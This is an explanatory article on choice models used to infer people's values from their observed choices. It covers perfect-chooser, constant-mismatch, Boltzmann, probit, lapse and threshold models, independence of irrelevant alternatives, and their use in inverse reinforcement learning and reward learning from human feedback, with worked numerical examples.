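# Choice models for inferring human values from observed choices

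## Why inferring values from choices needs a model of error

A choice model is a rule that gives the probability that a person with certain values will choose each available option. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers often use such rules in reverse, estimating a person's values by finding which values would have made their recorded choices likely. Transport planners have forecast train ridership this way, and companies that train language models use the same kind of rule to learn from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. People sometimes choose against their own values, so their behaviour doesn't directly reveal what they value most, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding how to treat those choices.

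### A lunch, and the terms for describing it

On a cold day, Ana has half an hour for lunch. The canteen has lentil soup and a cheese sandwich, and she takes the soup. An onlooker wants to infer her values from this choice.

The soup and the sandwich are the *options*. Together they form the *choice set*, the options the onlooker thinks Ana was choosing among. If there was also a salad that she never saw, an onlooker who includes it has the choice set wrong. The *context* is whatever in the situation affects how good the options are for her, here the cold and the half hour.

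A *reward function*, which economists usually call a utility function, represents Ana's values by giving higher scores to the states, actions or outputs she values more. Suppose hers gives the soup 5 and the sandwich 3. Each score is the option's *desirability in context*, meaning how good it is by her own values in the situation she faces. The *desirability gap*, written Δ, is the difference between two such scores, so here Δ = 2. If she had five minutes for lunch instead of thirty, the same values might give the soup 1 and the sandwich 3, making the sandwich the better choice.

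### Bayes' rule applied to values

Nobody can observe the 5 and the 3, so the onlooker has to compare candidates. Write R for a candidate reward function, c for the choice, x for the context and C for the choice set. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | c, x, C) = P(c | R, x, C) × P(R) ÷ Σ P(c | R′, x, C) × P(R′)

where the sum runs over every candidate R′. P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the onlooker gave to R before seeing the choice. P(c | R, x, C) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed choice if R were Ana's true reward function. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of R once the choice is in. With a series of choices the likelihoods multiply, provided that one choice does not influence the next except through Ana's values and the recorded contexts. Maximum-likelihood estimation, the common alternative, leaves out the prior and picks the R with the highest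 likelihood.

The onlooker gets the prior from what they already knew about people like Ana, and the choices from the record. Neither source gives the likelihood, so the onlooker also needs a choice model, which is a rule for how someone with reward function R would behave.

### What goes wrong with a perfect chooser

The simplest such rule assumes that people never err, so it gives probability 1 to the option with the highest desirability in context and 0 to every other option. Suppose the onlooker has two candidates for Ana's values, each with a prior of one half: S, which ranks soup highest on cold days with time to spare, and W, which ranks the sandwich highest on those days. On such a day, Ana takes the soup. This choice has probability 0 under W, so the posterior for S rises to 1, even though the onlooker has seen only one choice.

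Ana takes the soup on each of the next eight such days. On the tenth day, she is reading a message on her phone and picks up the sandwich. That choice has probability 0 under S, so the likelihood of S over all ten days is nine ones multiplied by a zero. Multiplying this by any prior, even 0.99, gives 0, so a single slip rules out S even if S is true. The likelihood of W is also 0, because each of the nine soup choices has probability 0 under W. The denominator in Bayes' rule is therefore 0, and the posterior is undefined.

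Adding candidates makes the problem worse. The onlooker might add an odd candidate, T, with a prior of one in a million, under which Ana prefers soup on the first nine of these days and a sandwich on the tenth. Only T fits every choice, so its posterior probability would be one. An onlooker who assumes a perfect chooser must interpret every slip as a preference, and with enough candidates, some reward function will always make the slip the best choice.

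Without an error term, a choice model can assign zero likelihood to a real person's choices. *Probabilistic models of behavior*, an online chapter on estimating economic models from experiments, illustrates this with an experiment by Halevy, Persitz and Zrill. Participants divided tokens between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with even odds. Each participant did this 22 times at varying rates of exchange between the assets. If a single number, r, describes a person's attitude to risk, someone who chooses without error will hold the two assets in a ratio equal to the rate of exchange raised to the power 1/r. Almost any allocation therefore implies one exact value of r, and if a participant's 22 allocations imply more than one, the likelihood is zero for every value of r. With an error term added, the estimates for one participant were an r of about 0.64 and a typical error of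 about 0.14 of the available range. Where the budget would buy at most 100 units of an asset, that is an error of about 14 units, which is too large to attribute to rounding.

The same problem arises when the data come from many people. Rawat and Rust (2026) call it "statistical degeneracy" in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal rule prescribes one action in each situation, but people in what looks like the same situation typically act differently, and a model of perfect choice cannot explain that variation.

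### The mismatch probability

So a choice model has to include a *mismatch probability*, the chance that the observed choice is not the option the chooser's values rank highest. Versions of it are called constant error or tremble in experimental economics, lapse in the study of perception, and label flip in machine learning. These terms do not all mean quite the same thing. A lapse, for instance, is usually a random choice, which will sometimes be the preferred option. Engineers also build a mismatch probability into learning programs so that the programs keep trying different actions. Under an "ε-greedy" rule, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a program takes the action it currently scores highest with probability 1 − ε and a randomly selected inferior one with probability ε.

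Suppose the onlooker assumes that Ana takes the wrong lunch one time in ten. Over the ten days, S now has a likelihood of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, so the slip lowers S's likelihood without ruling S out. W has a likelihood of 0.1⁹ × 0.9, roughly one in a billion. T, which fits every choice, has 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The sandwich day raises the odds of T against S by a factor of nine, but T's prior is only one in a million, so S is still favored over T by about 56,000 to one.

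The factor of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, so it depends on the assumed error rate. If the onlooker thinks Ana errs one time in a hundred, a single lunch can shift the odds by a factor of 99. If she errs half the time, the factor is 1 and her lunches carry no information about which of the two she values more. The onlooker cannot simply read the error rate from her choices, because the same choices may fit one set of values with few errors or another with many. The error rate may also differ from lunch to lunch. Many models make mismatches rarer as Δ grows, including the widely used Boltzmann model, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β × desirability) for some positive number β.

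*Probabilistic models of behavior* gives two reasons to expect mismatches in an experiment. People decide with some noise, and the researcher's utility function is only an approximation, so participants may be maximising something the researcher has not written down. The difference matters when inferring a person's values. If Ana picked up the sandwich because of her phone, the choice was a mistake by her own standards. But she may have picked it up because she had a meeting in five minutes, which the onlooker didn't know about. In that case her choice was right by her own standards, and it conflicts only with the onlooker's picture of her values. An onlooker who treats that mismatch as an error discards good evidence that she cares about being on time.

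### Two traditions

Psychologists found a way to use inconsistent choices for measurement. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), noted that when the same observer is asked repeatedly which of two weights is heavier or which of two handwriting specimens is better, the answers vary. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates, and he used the proportion of answers each way to work out how far apart two specimens lie on a scale. In his simplest case, an observer who prefers specimen A in 84 percent of comparisons puts it about 1.4 units above B, where a unit is the standard deviation of a single impression. An observer who preferred A every time would reveal their order but no definite distance, so the measurement depends on inconsistency. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce instead proposed the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not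 depend on what else is available. The economist Daniel McFadden turned this work into a practical statistical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. He was thinking of whole populations, in which choices can differ because tastes differ, even if nobody makes a mistake. His test case was BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. As McFadden recalled in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips, his team's model predicted 6.3 percent, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He added that they had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and how much they would still use the bus. A model can therefore predict the total accurately even when it misjudges some of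 the preferences behind it.

The other tradition began in computer science. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, with the reward function given in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Russell (1998) posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper that already cited the economists John Rust and Thomas Sargent. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell supplied algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for reward functions that would make it so. Rawat and Rust recount the main objection to this assumption, which Ziebart and colleagues raised in 2010. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and any list of features leaves out things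 the demonstrator cared about. By then, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had recast the problem in Bayesian form, with a prior over reward functions and a likelihood in which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible. Their likelihood formula has the same shape as McFadden's, but they interpreted the randomness in it as the demonstrator's error, while economists in McFadden's line mostly attribute it to reasons the chooser can see and the analyst can't.

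### Why AI researchers took up the question

According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell had two motives. They thought the method might help to model how people and animals learn, and they wanted reward functions for machines to optimize, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Chess has a simple reward function, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no such formula, but many people can demonstrate these tasks to a machine.

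The argument for inferring a reward function, instead of having the machine copy people directly, is that copied behaviour may be useless once the situation changes, while the goal behind it can still apply. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes when it explains the approach using self-driving cars. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Routes chosen with the estimated reward function were 16 to 24 percent better on the team's measure of quality.

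Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. A bad choice model can therefore do more harm in reinforcement learning. An economist who mistakes a person's error for a preference will make a worse forecast, whereas a machine built to maximise the estimated reward will pursue what the person chose by mistake.

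That prospect is part of why AI safety researchers became interested. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's as a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the machine does not know at the start. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, uses the terms "value learning" and "desirability learning" for scoring how desirable different states of the world are. He proposed inferring the scores partly from people's choices between pairs of alternatives, using models descended from Thurstone's. By then, such models were also becoming part of ordinary engineering. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, is used to fine-tune language models, including ChatGPT, on human feedback, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning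 using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the choice model's assumptions about error determine how far that one judgment should move the estimate of what people want.

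## The main choice models and how often each expects a mismatch

Choice models differ mainly in how the probability of a mismatch changes with the gap in desirability between the options. If Ana likes the soup only slightly more than the sandwich, most models predict that she will often choose the sandwich anyway. If she likes the soup far more, some models predict that she will almost never choose the sandwich, while others still predict it one time in ten. This difference determines how much an observer should infer from an unexpected choice.

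In the formulas below, uᵢ is option i's desirability in context, k is the number of options in the choice set, and Δ is the gap in desirability between the better and worse of two options.

### Constant mismatch

The constant-mismatch model gives the best option a probability of 1 − ε and each of the other k − 1 options a probability of ε/(k − 1). With ε = 0.1 and three lunches to choose from, Ana picks the best one nine times in ten and each of the others one time in twenty. These probabilities don't depend on how much better the best lunch is, so she is as likely to pick a lunch she detests as one she likes almost as much as the best.

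This model is a reasonable description of errors that have nothing to do with the options, such as pressing the wrong button, but it describes close decisions badly. If a tiny change in Ana's values lifts the soup from just below the sandwich to just above it, her probability of taking the soup jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. The model also leaves no way to learn how much better one option is than another. Even a thousand observed lunches would reveal only that Ana ranks the soup above the sandwich, because Thurstone's way of measuring distances fails when the answers conflict equally often for every pair.

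### The Boltzmann model

Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(β uᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(β uⱼ)

where the sum runs over every option in the choice set. Suppose β = 1 and Ana scores the soup at 5, a salad at 4 and the sandwich at 3. The three exponentials are about 148, 55 and 20, and dividing each by their total gives 0.67 for the soup, 0.24 for the salad and 0.09 for the sandwich.

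For two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by the worse option's exponential gives a mismatch probability of 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). When the gap Δ is zero, this probability is one half. The odds of choosing the better option are exp(βΔ), so when β = 1, each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every score cancels out. The size of β means nothing by itself, since multiplying all the scores by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves β out. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) keeps it, with one value for people's demonstrations to a robot and another for their comparisons of its movements. A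 person may steer a robot arm clumsily and still be a good judge of which of two movements was better.

With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Zermelo gave each player a "playing strength" γ, and player i beats player j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). If each player's score is the logarithm of their strength, this is the exponential formula with β = 1.

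Researchers have derived the same formula from several accounts of why people err. In one, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence for one reaches a barrier. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of this kind, in which the gap in reward sets how strongly the evidence drifts towards the better option, and a more cautious person has a higher barrier. If one ignores response times and looks only at choices, the model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry. In this account, a person errs by deciding before the evidence is clear, which rarely happens when the gap is large because evidence for the better option builds up quickly.

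### Gaussian noise on each option

The probit model adds a random amount to the desirability of each option, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes the person chooses the option with the higher total. The difference between two such amounts has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so the mismatch probability is Φ(−Δ/(√2 σ)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probit model is the simplest case of Thurstone's model.

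Two accounts of error lead to this curve. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) shows that they make different predictions once a person makes several comparisons. In the first account, the person can barely tell the options apart, and the errors are independent from one comparison to the next. In the second, the noise affects how much an option seems to be worth, so every comparison involving that option shares it. If Ana has a cold and soup seems bland to her today, that affects both her choice between soup and a sandwich and her choice between soup and salad. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two choices as if their errors were independent would count the effect of the cold twice.

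Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person choosing between room temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. They drew the noise once for each temperature and generated 80 comparisons. A model with new errors in every comparison fitted the noise as if it reflected real preferences, recovered the wrong utility curve and understated the uncertainty in it.

Probit and Boltzmann make similar predictions for moderate gaps. With σ at about 1.15 and β = 1, they agree at a gap of 1 and differ by only about one percentage point at a gap of 2. Their mismatch rates diverge at large gaps. At a gap of 10, Boltzmann predicts a mismatch in about one of every 22,000 choices, and probit predicts fewer than one in two billion. A single bizarre choice is therefore much stronger evidence against the assumed values under probit.

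### Lapses, and the damage one wild choice can do

People sometimes choose without looking. The Boltzmann model with lapses assumes that with probability λ the person picks at random and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule. For two options the mismatch probability is

λ/2 + (1 − λ)/(1 + exp(βΔ)).

The first term is λ/2 because a random pick is the worse option half the time. The mismatch probability never falls below λ/2, however large the gap.

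In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. The team fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, but assumed a 10 percent chance that the contractor answers uniformly at random. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, however large the difference in reward. Under this assumption, contractors get even the most obvious comparison wrong 5 percent of the time, because half of the random answers are right.

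The floor limits how much one slip can shift the odds between candidate descriptions of a rater's values. Suppose her finger slips and she picks a clip that scores 10 lower than the other by her own values. Candidate S describes her values correctly, while candidate W scores the clip she picked 1 higher than the other. With β = 1 and no lapses, her answer has a probability of about 0.000045 under S and 0.73 under W, so the slip shifts the odds towards W by a factor of about 16,000. It would take ten ordinary answers to undo this, if in each she picks a clip that scores 1 higher than the other under S and 1 lower under W. With λ = 0.1, the slip has a probability of 0.05 under S and 0.71 under W, so the factor is about 14 and three ordinary answers undo it.

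With two options and a lapse rate of λ, every answer has a probability between λ/2 and 1 − λ/2, so no single answer can shift the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of (2 − λ)/λ, which is 19 when λ = 0.1. Without lapses, there is no limit on how far one answer can shift the odds.

The floor also reduces the effect of wrong answers on a program that adjusts its reward function in small steps to make the recorded answers more likely. Each answer changes the estimated gap in proportion to the slope of its log-likelihood. For a wrong answer at a gap of 10, this slope is almost 1, close to its maximum, under the plain Boltzmann model with β = 1. With λ = 0.1 it is less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect. Label smoothing, which some developers of language models use, is based on a similar idea.

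The drawback of this protection is that a surprising choice may be sincere. If Ana refuses the soup because she is allergic to lentils, an onlooker who allows for lapses learns less from her refusal than they should. Seeing her refuse repeatedly solves much of this problem. Random lapses rarely come three in a row, and three refusals that each shift the odds by a factor of 14 together shift them by a factor of about 2,800.

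### Letting people answer "about equal"

Some errors arise only because people have to pick between two options that seem alike. In 1956 Luce proposed that people notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold δ, the "just noticeable difference". Suppose δ = 1 and Ana scores the soup at 5, the salad at 4.2 and the sandwich at 3.4. She reports no difference between soup and salad, or between salad and sandwich, yet she prefers soup to the sandwich. A person who follows this rule exactly never picks a noticeably worse option, so the rule has the same weakness as the perfect-chooser model.

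Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, combined a threshold with Boltzmann error. With β = 1, the probabilities for a gap of Δ are

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(worse option) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + Δ))

and "about equal" takes whatever probability remains. If δ = 0, nothing remains and the formulas reduce to the ordinary Boltzmann model. If δ = 1 and the two options are equally good, the person answers "about equal" 46 percent of the time.

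In their simulations of cars and robots, offering this answer reduced the number of wrong answers consistently. The formula itself implies a reduction, since at a gap of 1 the chance of picking the worse option falls from 0.269 to 0.119. Their trials with human participants used only forced choices between two movements, so they do not test whether people use the extra answer as the formula assumes.

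Christiano and colleagues also let raters call two clips equally good. They had no separate formula for this answer and recorded it as half a vote for each clip, which pushes the estimated gap towards zero. When raters said they could not compare two clips, which is different from a tie, the team left the pair out. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of laptops, where one may be faster and another lighter. They model the chooser with several utility functions and let the chooser keep every option that no other option beats on all of them. Recording the two laptops as "about equal" would wrongly suggest that they are almost equally desirable on a single scale.

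### The models side by side

The table gives the probability of picking the worse of two options. The last column adds how often the person answers "about equal" if the model allows that answer.

| Gap Δ | Constant mismatch, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Probit, σ = 1.15 | Boltzmann with lapses, β = 1, λ = 0.1 | Boltzmann with threshold, β = 1, δ = 1 | Answers "about equal" under the threshold model |
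|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.378 | 0.379 | 0.390 | 0.182 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.119 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.157 | 0.047 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

These numbers determine how informative each choice is. Suppose two candidate reward functions agree on the size of a gap but disagree about which option is better. Under the constant-mismatch model, one choice shifts the odds between them by a factor of 9, whatever the gap. Under the Boltzmann model, the factor is only 1.6 at a gap of 0.5, but 55 at a gap of 4. Adding lapses to the Boltzmann model reduces the 55 to 14 but hardly changes the 1.6. If Ana is a Boltzmann chooser, an onlooker who assumes constant mismatch will therefore infer too much from her close choices and too little from her easy ones.

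### Values that change from one choice to the next

Random-preference models attribute variation in a person's choices to variation in their values and assume no error. The person always chooses the best option by the values they hold at that moment. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of a person who likes one room temperature for relaxing and another for exercise.

The probability of a mismatch is zero when we compare Ana's choice with her values at that moment, but mismatches still occur when we compare it with her average values. Suppose the gap between her values for soup and sandwich varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with average Δ and standard deviation s. She then takes the option with the lower average value a fraction Φ(−Δ/s) of the time, which is the same probit curve as before. We therefore cannot tell from choices between a single pair of options whether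 Ana makes errors or changes her mind.

With other patterns of variation, the average gap no longer determines the mismatch probability. Suppose the soup leads by 3 on four days in five and the sandwich leads by 2 on the fifth. The soup leads by 2 on average, and Ana takes the sandwich 20 percent of the time. If the sandwich leads by 7 on the fifth day, the soup's average lead falls to 1, but she still takes the sandwich 20 percent of the time. If the sandwich leads by 17 on that day, it is better on average, but she still takes the soup on most days.

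Changing values can also produce a pattern that models based on a single gap cannot. Suppose Ana has three equally common moods. In one she ranks soup over sandwich over salad, in another sandwich over salad over soup, and in the last salad over soup over sandwich. She then prefers soup to sandwich, sandwich to salad, and salad to soup, each two times in three. No fixed set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Fang and colleagues say that mixtures of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, can represent such variation, but warn that these mixtures are very hard to analyse.

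The same ambiguity affects data from many people. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers choices between a lottery and a sure payment, and attributes the share of people who take the lottery to both noise within each person and differences between people. If 30 percent take the lottery, perhaps 30 percent of the population always would, or perhaps everyone has the same preferences and each person takes it 30 percent of the time. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two cases.

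### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

When there are more than two options, a choice model must also specify how adding an option affects choices among the others. Under Luce's axiom, also called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the odds between the existing options stay the same. If Ana takes soup four times as often as the sandwich when the canteen has nothing else, she should still take it four times as often after the canteen adds a salad.

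The constant-mismatch model violates this rule. With ε = 0.1 and only two lunches, the odds of soup over sandwich are 9 to 1. If the canteen adds a salad that Ana likes less than either, the odds become 18 to 1, because the error probability is now split between the sandwich and the salad. If it instead adds a curry that she likes more than either, soup and sandwich become equally likely. The Boltzmann model satisfies the rule, because the denominator of its formula cancels out of any ratio of choice probabilities, but it no longer does once lapses are added.

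Luce also argued in the other direction, deriving the exponential formula from the rule. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) presents this derivation in four steps.

1. Assume that the odds of option a over option b depend only on the gap between them, and write ψ(d) for the odds at a gap of d.
2. Take three options, a, b and c. The odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. If the first two gaps are d₁ and d₂, the gap between a and c is d₁ + d₂. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).
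3. Assume that a better option is always more likely, so that ψ rises with the gap. If a gap of 1 gives odds of r, a gap of 2 must give r², and a gap of one half must give √r. The same reasoning fixes ψ at every fraction, and because ψ only rises, it cannot stray from the curve in between. Hence ψ(d) = rᵈ, which is exp(βd) with β equal to the natural logarithm of r.
4. Each option's probability is therefore proportional to exp(βu). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the Boltzmann formula.

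The assumption in step 1 is stronger than Luce's axiom because it also requires equal gaps to give equal odds. Step 2 needs a third option because, with only two, many rising curves satisfy the rule, including probit. Pitis concludes that the exponential form is a natural choice for the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train language models, but that the rule does not require it.

### Yellott's result on noise

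Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out when Thurstone's noisy impressions and Luce's axiom lead to the same choice probabilities. Holman and Marley had already shown that Thurstone's model satisfies Luce's axiom if the noise on each option is independent and follows a double exponential (Gumbel) distribution instead of a normal one.

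The calculation is short. A standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Option i wins at level x if its own total equals x and every other total is lower. Multiplying these probabilities together and writing S for the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all options gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(uᵢ − x) exp(−S exp(−x)) dx = exp(uᵢ) ÷ S

which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Noise with half the spread gives β = 2.

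Yellott proved that for choices among three options, the double exponential is the only noise distribution that makes Thurstone's model equivalent to Luce's axiom, though other distributions also work for pairs. An economist who uses the Boltzmann formula for choices among several trains, and explains it by independent noise, is therefore assuming that the noise is double exponential.

Yellott also showed that a weaker assumption leads to the same distribution. Suppose a host offers coffee, tea and milk, and then offers two identical cups of each. If duplicating every option equally in this way never changes the probability of choosing coffee, independent noise must again be double exponential. This assumption is easy to accept because every drink gains a copy.

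### Pitis's theorem

Pitis extends Luce's argument from the probability of each choice to the value of having a choice. His subject is an artificial agent that acts in a series of situations. In each one it has a set of actions to choose from, and the axioms concern both how it chooses and how much the set is worth to it. The theorem says that if the agent satisfies them, it must choose by the Boltzmann formula, and the value of a choice set must be

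V = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β uⱼ).

This exceeds the average desirability of the actions the agent takes by the entropy of its choice probabilities (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) divided by β. The extra amount conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which a random mixture of outcomes is worth exactly their weighted average. Pitis avoids the conflict by applying that principle only to chance events in the environment, and treats the extra amount as the value of being able to choose.

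Most of what is new in the theorem comes from a condition Pitis calls Value IIA, which requires the probability of an action to depend only on how much value the set would lose without it. For example, if two actions are each worth 3 and β = 1, the set containing both is worth 3 + ln 2, or about 3.69. Removing either action lowers that value by 0.69, so the theorem's formula for the probability, 1 − exp(−β × loss), gives one half for each.

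Pitis describes this axiom as "a strong assumption, doing much of the work". The theorem needs at least three actions and does not determine the value of β. Pitis also uses the axioms to say how an agent should choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe how people do choose. The theorem can justify building a machine that follows the Boltzmann rule, but it is not evidence that people like Ana follow it, which has to be tested by experiment.

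### A second bus

The best-known objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives comes from the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. In its popular version, a commuter finds the car and a red bus equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The Boltzmann formula now gives each option a probability of one third, so it predicts that the commuter will drive a third of the time instead of half, although nothing about the journey has changed. With ten identical buses, the car's predicted share falls to one eleventh.

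A more sensible prediction is that the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the two buses. Adding the blue bus then raises the odds of car over red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which the rule forbids. Pitis's formula for the value of a choice set has the same problem. If the car and the bus are both worth 3 and β = 1, adding the repainted bus raises the value of the set from 3.69 to 4.10.

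This problem comes from treating the buses' noise as independent, so switching to normal noise alone does not fix it. Three equally good options with independent noise of the same spread each win a third of the time, whether the noise is normal or Gumbel. But whatever makes the red bus unattractive on a given morning, such as rain at the bus stop, makes the blue one unattractive too. A probit model can account for this by letting the two buses share their noise.

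Pitis gives a modern version in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule gives the ten paraphrases together 91 percent of the probability and the one distinct response 9 percent. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem when the options are a robot's possible movements.

Duplicates are the extreme case, but a new option can also draw unevenly from existing options when all of them are distinct. Pitis shows this with an agent whose values change from one choice to the next. Option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal chance, b is worth 0 or 4 with equal chance, and c is always worth 3. When only a and b are available, the agent chooses a in three of the four possible cases, so the odds of a over b are 3 to 1. When c is added, the agent chooses it instead of a in the case where a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, so the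 odds fall to 2 to 1.

In McFadden's nested logit model of 1978, the analyst groups similar options into nests and applies the Boltzmann rule twice, once between nests and once within the chosen nest. The score of the bus nest is (1/βₙ) × ln Σ exp(βₙ u), where the sum runs over the buses and βₙ is the rationality parameter inside the nest. With β = 1 between nests and βₙ = 1, the car's share is one third, as before. It rises to 41 percent with βₙ = 2 and 48 percent with βₙ = 10, and approaches one half as βₙ grows. The analyst must know which options belong together. That is obvious for red and blue buses, but grouping a thousand possible answers to a question requires judging which differences matter to the person choosing.

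## From observed choices to an estimate of desirability in context

Tom can cycle to work or take the bus. An onlooker sees him cycle on 7 of 10 dry days and 2 of 10 wet days, and wants to know how much he minds the rain. The onlooker can estimate this with a choice model, but first needs a way to write down Tom's possible values so that each candidate gives cycling one score for dry days and another for wet days.

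### Weights and features

The usual way is a weighted sum. A *feature* is a measurable property of an option in its context, and a *weight* is the value the person places on one unit of it. An option's desirability in context is then

u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Let the bus have 0 on every feature. Cycling has one feature that equals 1 every day and another that equals 1 only when it rains. Under values A, these features have weights of 1 and −3, so the gap in favour of cycling is +1 on dry days and −2 on wet ones. Under values B, the weights are 1 and 0, so the gap is +1 in any weather. In both cases, the weather changes the features but not the weights. The rain has to be included as a feature of cycling, because if it made the bus and the bicycle equally unpleasant, it would cancel out of the gap and we could learn nothing about it from Tom's choices.

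Context can also change how much a feature matters. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. The robot's distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off, although the owner cares equally about safety either way. The paper's method first uses people's answers to learn how context affects each feature, then learns the features' weights. With simulated users whose preferences followed this pattern, it needed about a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned both at once. Real people differed in how they wanted context to affect a feature. When 12 participants taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on the utensil's sharpness, six wanted much the same thing and the other six described five variants of it.

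### What twenty mornings show about the rain

The onlooker compares A and B by dividing the probability of the record under A by its probability under B. This *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which the record multiplies the odds of A over B.

Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, Tom cycles with probability 0.731 when the gap is +1. Both A and B put the dry gap at +1, so they give the seven dry rides and three dry bus trips the same probability, 0.731⁷ × 0.269³ for any given order, and the dry days don't affect the relative odds of A and B. On wet days, A gives cycling a probability of only 0.119, while B still gives it 0.731. Each wet day on the bus multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.881/0.269, or 3.275, and each wet ride divides them by 0.731/0.119, or 6.13. Eight wet bus days and two wet rides multiply the odds by 3.275⁸ ÷ 6.13², or about 352. If the onlooker thought A and B equally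 likely at the start, A now has a probability of 99.7 percent.

Under constant mismatch with ε = 0.1, each wet day on the bus multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each wet ride divides them by 9. Together, the eight bus days and two rides multiply the odds by 9⁸/9² = 9⁶, or 531,441. With ε = 0.25, the daily factor is 3 and the combined factor is 3⁶, or 729.

| Choice model | A wet day on the bus multiplies the odds of A by | A wet ride divides them by | All ten wet days |
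|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 3.275 | 6.13 | 352 |
| Constant mismatch, ε = 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 531,441 |
| Constant mismatch, ε = 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 729 |

The constant-mismatch model only counts the choices for and against each hypothesis, while the Boltzmann model also accounts for how much better one option was than the other. In the Boltzmann model, a wet ride counts more than a wet bus trip because riding in the rain is 2 worse for Tom than taking the bus if A is true, whereas taking the bus is only 1 worse than riding if B is true. If A made the wet gap −4 instead of −2, the constant-mismatch ratios would not change, but the Boltzmann ratio would drop from 352 to 19, because someone who hated the rain that much should hardly ever have cycled in it, and Tom did so twice.

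Changing ε from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the ratio by a factor of 729, although Tom's behaviour is the same. The onlooker may have no idea what ε is, and could let each hypothesis have the value that fits it best. If A is true, Tom went against his values on three dry days and two wet ones, 5 days in 20, so the best ε is 0.25. If B is true, he did so on three dry days and eight wet ones, 11 in 20. An ε above 0.5 would mean that he usually takes the option he likes less, so the onlooker stops at 0.5, where every choice is a coin toss. The ratio is now

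(0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) ÷ 0.5²⁰ = 13.7.

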